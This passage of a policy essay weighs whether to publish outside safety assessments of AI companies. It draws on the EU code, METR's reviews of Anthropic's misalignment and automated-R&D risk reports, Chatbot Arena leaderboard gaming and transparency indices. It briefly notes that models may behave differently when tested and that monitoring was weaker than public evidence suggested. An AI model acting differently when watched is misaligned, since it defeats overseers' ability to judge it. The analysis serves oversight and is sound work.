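Companies that sign the EU code send their detailed reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The code only encourages them to consider publishing more of their documentation. Because penalties under the AI Act have applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, companies have reason to satisfy the AI Office even if the public never sees their reports.

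### What an outside review adds

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's models in three areas. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received the report's internal version and responded in October with Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

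The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they weighed the reasons differently, attributing the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. A conclusion based on limited abilities stops holding as models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

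The public version of Anthropic's report omits some of Jurkovic and colleagues' evidence. Examples in the omitted material made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore learn that the public report is too favourable on this point, but not by how much, because the missing examples could be a few minor lapses or one serious failure.

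The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR could check the company's reasoning but not the facts behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and METR reports that its own conclusions did not change, but reviewers who know a company can block publication may be more cautious from the start.

METR has since had much closer access. According to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. It kept the right to redact confidential information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration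 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and describe the kinds of evidence involved, and it also published its overall conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. Anthropic's report alone would not have given readers an independent opinion on that.

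Outside review can also improve a report before the review is published. METR assessed the February and March 2026 versions of an earlier Anthropic report and expected the company to update the public version to resemble the March one (METR, 2026). Private feedback alone may have produced that change, though Anthropic knew that METR would publish its opinion.

### Whether publication would make frontier AI safer

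More disclosure is not the same as less danger. For published assessments to reduce the risk from frontier AI, five premises must hold:

1. The assessment is valid, so that a better result means a safer company or model.
2. Someone whose reaction matters to the company reads it.
3. The company can act on it.
4. Making real improvements costs the company less than gaming the assessment.
5. Publication does not cost too much candour or security.

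### Validity

Public leaderboards can mislead even when no individual score is falsified. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

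Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points above that version's true level on average, while a company that enters one version gets no such advantage. More votes after release would reduce this error, but the score would still be misleading if the ranked version differs from the one people use. In April 2025 Meta took second place on the leaderboard with an experimental version tuned for conversation, but its publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

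Safety assessments have the same weakness if companies can choose which tests to report. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index published evaluations of their models' abilities, but only two gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only IBM did so for its evaluations of risks. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score came from having seen the answers. Models may also behave differently when being tested.

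The indices are better at recording what companies write than at measuring what they do. Two members of the transparency index's team scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, so the criteria are fairly clear, but this agreement doesn't show whether a high score means a safer model. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

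Reviewers' opinions also affect the grades. Axios points out that several panellists share serious concerns about advanced AI, and Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Mistral's low grade may partly reflect that penalty, but its lack of a safety framework would be a weakness under any approach. Opinions matter most in the institute's "existential safety" area, where reviewers judge plans for models that do not yet exist.

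### Readers who matter

Consumers are unlikely to be the main readers of these assessments. There is no good evidence that people have switched AI models because of a safety grade, and long technical reports are hard even for experts to read. Business customers are more likely readers, since a company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. The four companies in the transparency index that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Customers' demands may explain this gap, but with so few companies it could also reflect the priorities of IBM and two small firms.

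Journalists cover the assessments. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's November findings on Anthropic's speed with the chief executive's calls for slower progress. Such coverage could embarrass a company into acting, and it gives legislators and employees something to quote. But these findings were newsworthy because they were about speed, and a finding that a monitoring system misses some kinds of failure is harder to put in a headline.

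The transparency scores suggest that concern for reputation influences companies, but not much. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked between fourth and eighth out of 13 companies. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but see little benefit in reaching the top. If so, an index can establish a minimum level of transparency but will not make companies compete to be the most transparent.

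Regulators are the readers most likely to get a response from companies, because they can impose penalties. But they don't need a public report for that, and the EU code gives them the full report. Publication lets outsiders notice if the regulator does nothing.

### Acting on the results

Companies can fix many of the things that assessors criticise. After criticism, some improved their face-analysis programs within about six months. A company can publish a policy in an afternoon, add a reporting channel for staff, or test a model before employees use it widely. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI in July 2026 because some external testing had taken place only after broad internal use.

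Nobody yet knows how to do some of the other things. The best grade for existential safety in July 2026 was D+, and reviewers called even the most constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". A bad grade can push a company to spend more on research, but the company can't use a method that doesn't exist. The remaining option is to slow down or stop, and this is where competition matters most. A company that pauses alone loses customers to companies that continue, and the changed pledges suggest that the leading ones were unwilling to accept that loss.

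Published results also go out of date quickly. The transparency index published in December 2025 assessed the models that were companies' flagships that May. OpenAI had replaced its entry, o3, with GPT-5 four months before publication. The Future of Life Institute says the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index did not take account of new models from four of the eight companies. Late results can still be useful if they concern lasting features of a company, such as who has the power to stop a release, but not one model's weaknesses.

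### Improvement or gaming

The face-analysis companies could not easily game the follow-up audit, because outsiders ran it and the companies had no copy of the test. Improving their programs was probably the easiest way to get a better result.

A company assessed on its policies and documents can most easily respond by writing more of them. Reviewers for the July 2026 index found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy on paper but was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Meta would have scored better if the index had counted only the policy. The institute also looked at the record, which is harder and requires more judgement.

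AI companies, like nursing homes, supply much of the evidence about themselves. Hospital bills revealed falls that nursing homes had not reported, but no comparable outside record shows what happens inside an AI company, so a false report about internal monitoring would be hard to detect without access like METR's. Companies may also neglect whatever the published tests leave out, as nursing homes seem to have done with residents' quality of life.

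### Candour and security

Companies publish flattering results far more readily than worrying ones. Of 13 companies, 12 published results of ability tests, but only four tested risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a risk could expose a company to lawsuits from people it later harms. Copyright lawsuits give companies a similar reason to say little about training data. If a law makes companies publish every risk test, they may run fewer tests or report the results more vaguely.

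Publishing some information creates security risks. A detailed account of how a model helped testers attack a computer network could guide an attacker, and a description of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it. But companies can use security as an excuse. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information. A general description therefore seems to pose little risk.

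Anthropic's redactions raise a different problem. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research could help competitors do the same, so full publication might increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the company decides for itself what would help competitors, and the same redaction can also hide something embarrassing. METR partly guards against this by stating that redactions affected the evidence for its conclusions. This safeguard would work better if an official with no stake in the company could read the full text and confirm the reason for the redactions.

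### How AI companies differ from hospitals and factories

New York could compare surgeons by their patients' death rates because enough patients died to make the comparison possible. Catastrophes caused by AI are hopefully too rare for that. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless company has a 2% chance. The careful company then has a 95% chance of going five years without one, and the careless company has a 90% chance. If an assessor initially thought a company was equally likely to be careful or careless, five years without a catastrophe would lower the estimated chance that it was careless only from 50% to 49%. Assessors therefore have to judge safeguards and near misses, and they can't use outcomes to check whether they are judging the right things.

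Assessments of AI models have one statistical advantage over assessments of surgeons, because testers can run the same trial thousands of times. If one model fails 20 of 1,000 independent safety trials and another fails 40, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A surgeon's record of 150 patients a year cannot provide such clear evidence. The result applies only to the failures that the trials cover and to the model versions tested.

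With only nine companies to assess, a panel can read everything about them and a newspaper can name each one, which makes it easier to affect their reputations. But nine companies are too few for a good comparison group, and each can read the others' assessments. To test whether publication works, researchers would do better to randomise something smaller, such as which of many tested weaknesses they publish and which they report privately.

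AI products can also harm people who never chose them. Using a different chatbot would not protect anyone from a catastrophe in the way that picking a safer hospital can, in principle, protect a patient. Customers' choices would therefore protect the public only if they changed the most dangerous company's behavior. A serious accident at one company could bring strict rules for all of them, so the others have some reason to press it to improve, as nuclear utilities do through their private grades. But AI companies, unlike those utilities, compete directly to build the most capable product.

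### The case for and against

The case for publishing assessments is that it costs little and companies visibly respond to some of them. Companies answered more questions when researchers showed them draft scores, and the makers of face-analysis programs fixed a serious fault. Without publication, the public would have to rely on companies' own accounts. METR's reviews gave outsiders reasons to trust Anthropic's conclusion less as its models improve, and readers can learn even from a heavily redacted review where there is little public evidence. Because there are so few companies, one regulator or large customer who reads the assessments carefully could affect a large part of the industry.

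The case against publishing assessments is that it has mostly changed companies' documents, while their most burdensome commitments have become weaker. A tolerable grade may reassure people who do not know that the assessors could not check the facts. Companies that fear lawsuits may look less hard for problems, and pleasing reviewers takes effort away from safety research. Competition may also influence companies much more than embarrassment does.

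The objection about weaker commitments is serious. It shows that grades were too weak to make companies keep their pledges, but it does not show that publication failed, since companies might have dropped the pledges sooner with nobody watching. The objection about reassurance is a reason to publish margins of error and the limits of the evidence next to each grade. The risk to candour is the best reason to keep some things private, and it applies to some assessments much more than others.

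### What to publish

The results of repeatable tests on released models are the most suitable for publication, especially if an outsider runs the tests and keeps some of the questions secret. Such tests identify a specific fault, the company can usually fix it, and a second test can show whether it has. If the fault could help an attacker, the tester can give the company a fixed period to repair it before publishing, much as Buolamwini and Gebru gave advance notice of their results.

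Assessors can also easily publish whether a company kept a dated promise, and this measure is hard to game. Anyone can check whether the company released a risk report before the model or whether its framework still contains last year's pledge. A list of changed commitments would have shown the retreat from commitments to pause more clearly than an average grade did.

When a review needs confidential evidence, readers should at least be told the reviewer's conclusion, the reviewer's access and terms, and whether redactions affected the result. METR's recent reviews come close to this. The full review can go to a regulator.

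Precise league tables are poorly suited to publication because the differences between companies ranked next to each other are often smaller than the likely error. Broad bands would reflect this uncertainty better. Instructions for dangerous tests and details of unfixed weaknesses are the least suitable for publication. Staff reports of near misses should also stay confidential at first, as they do in aviation. Officials can later publish what went wrong without the names, as California plans to do.
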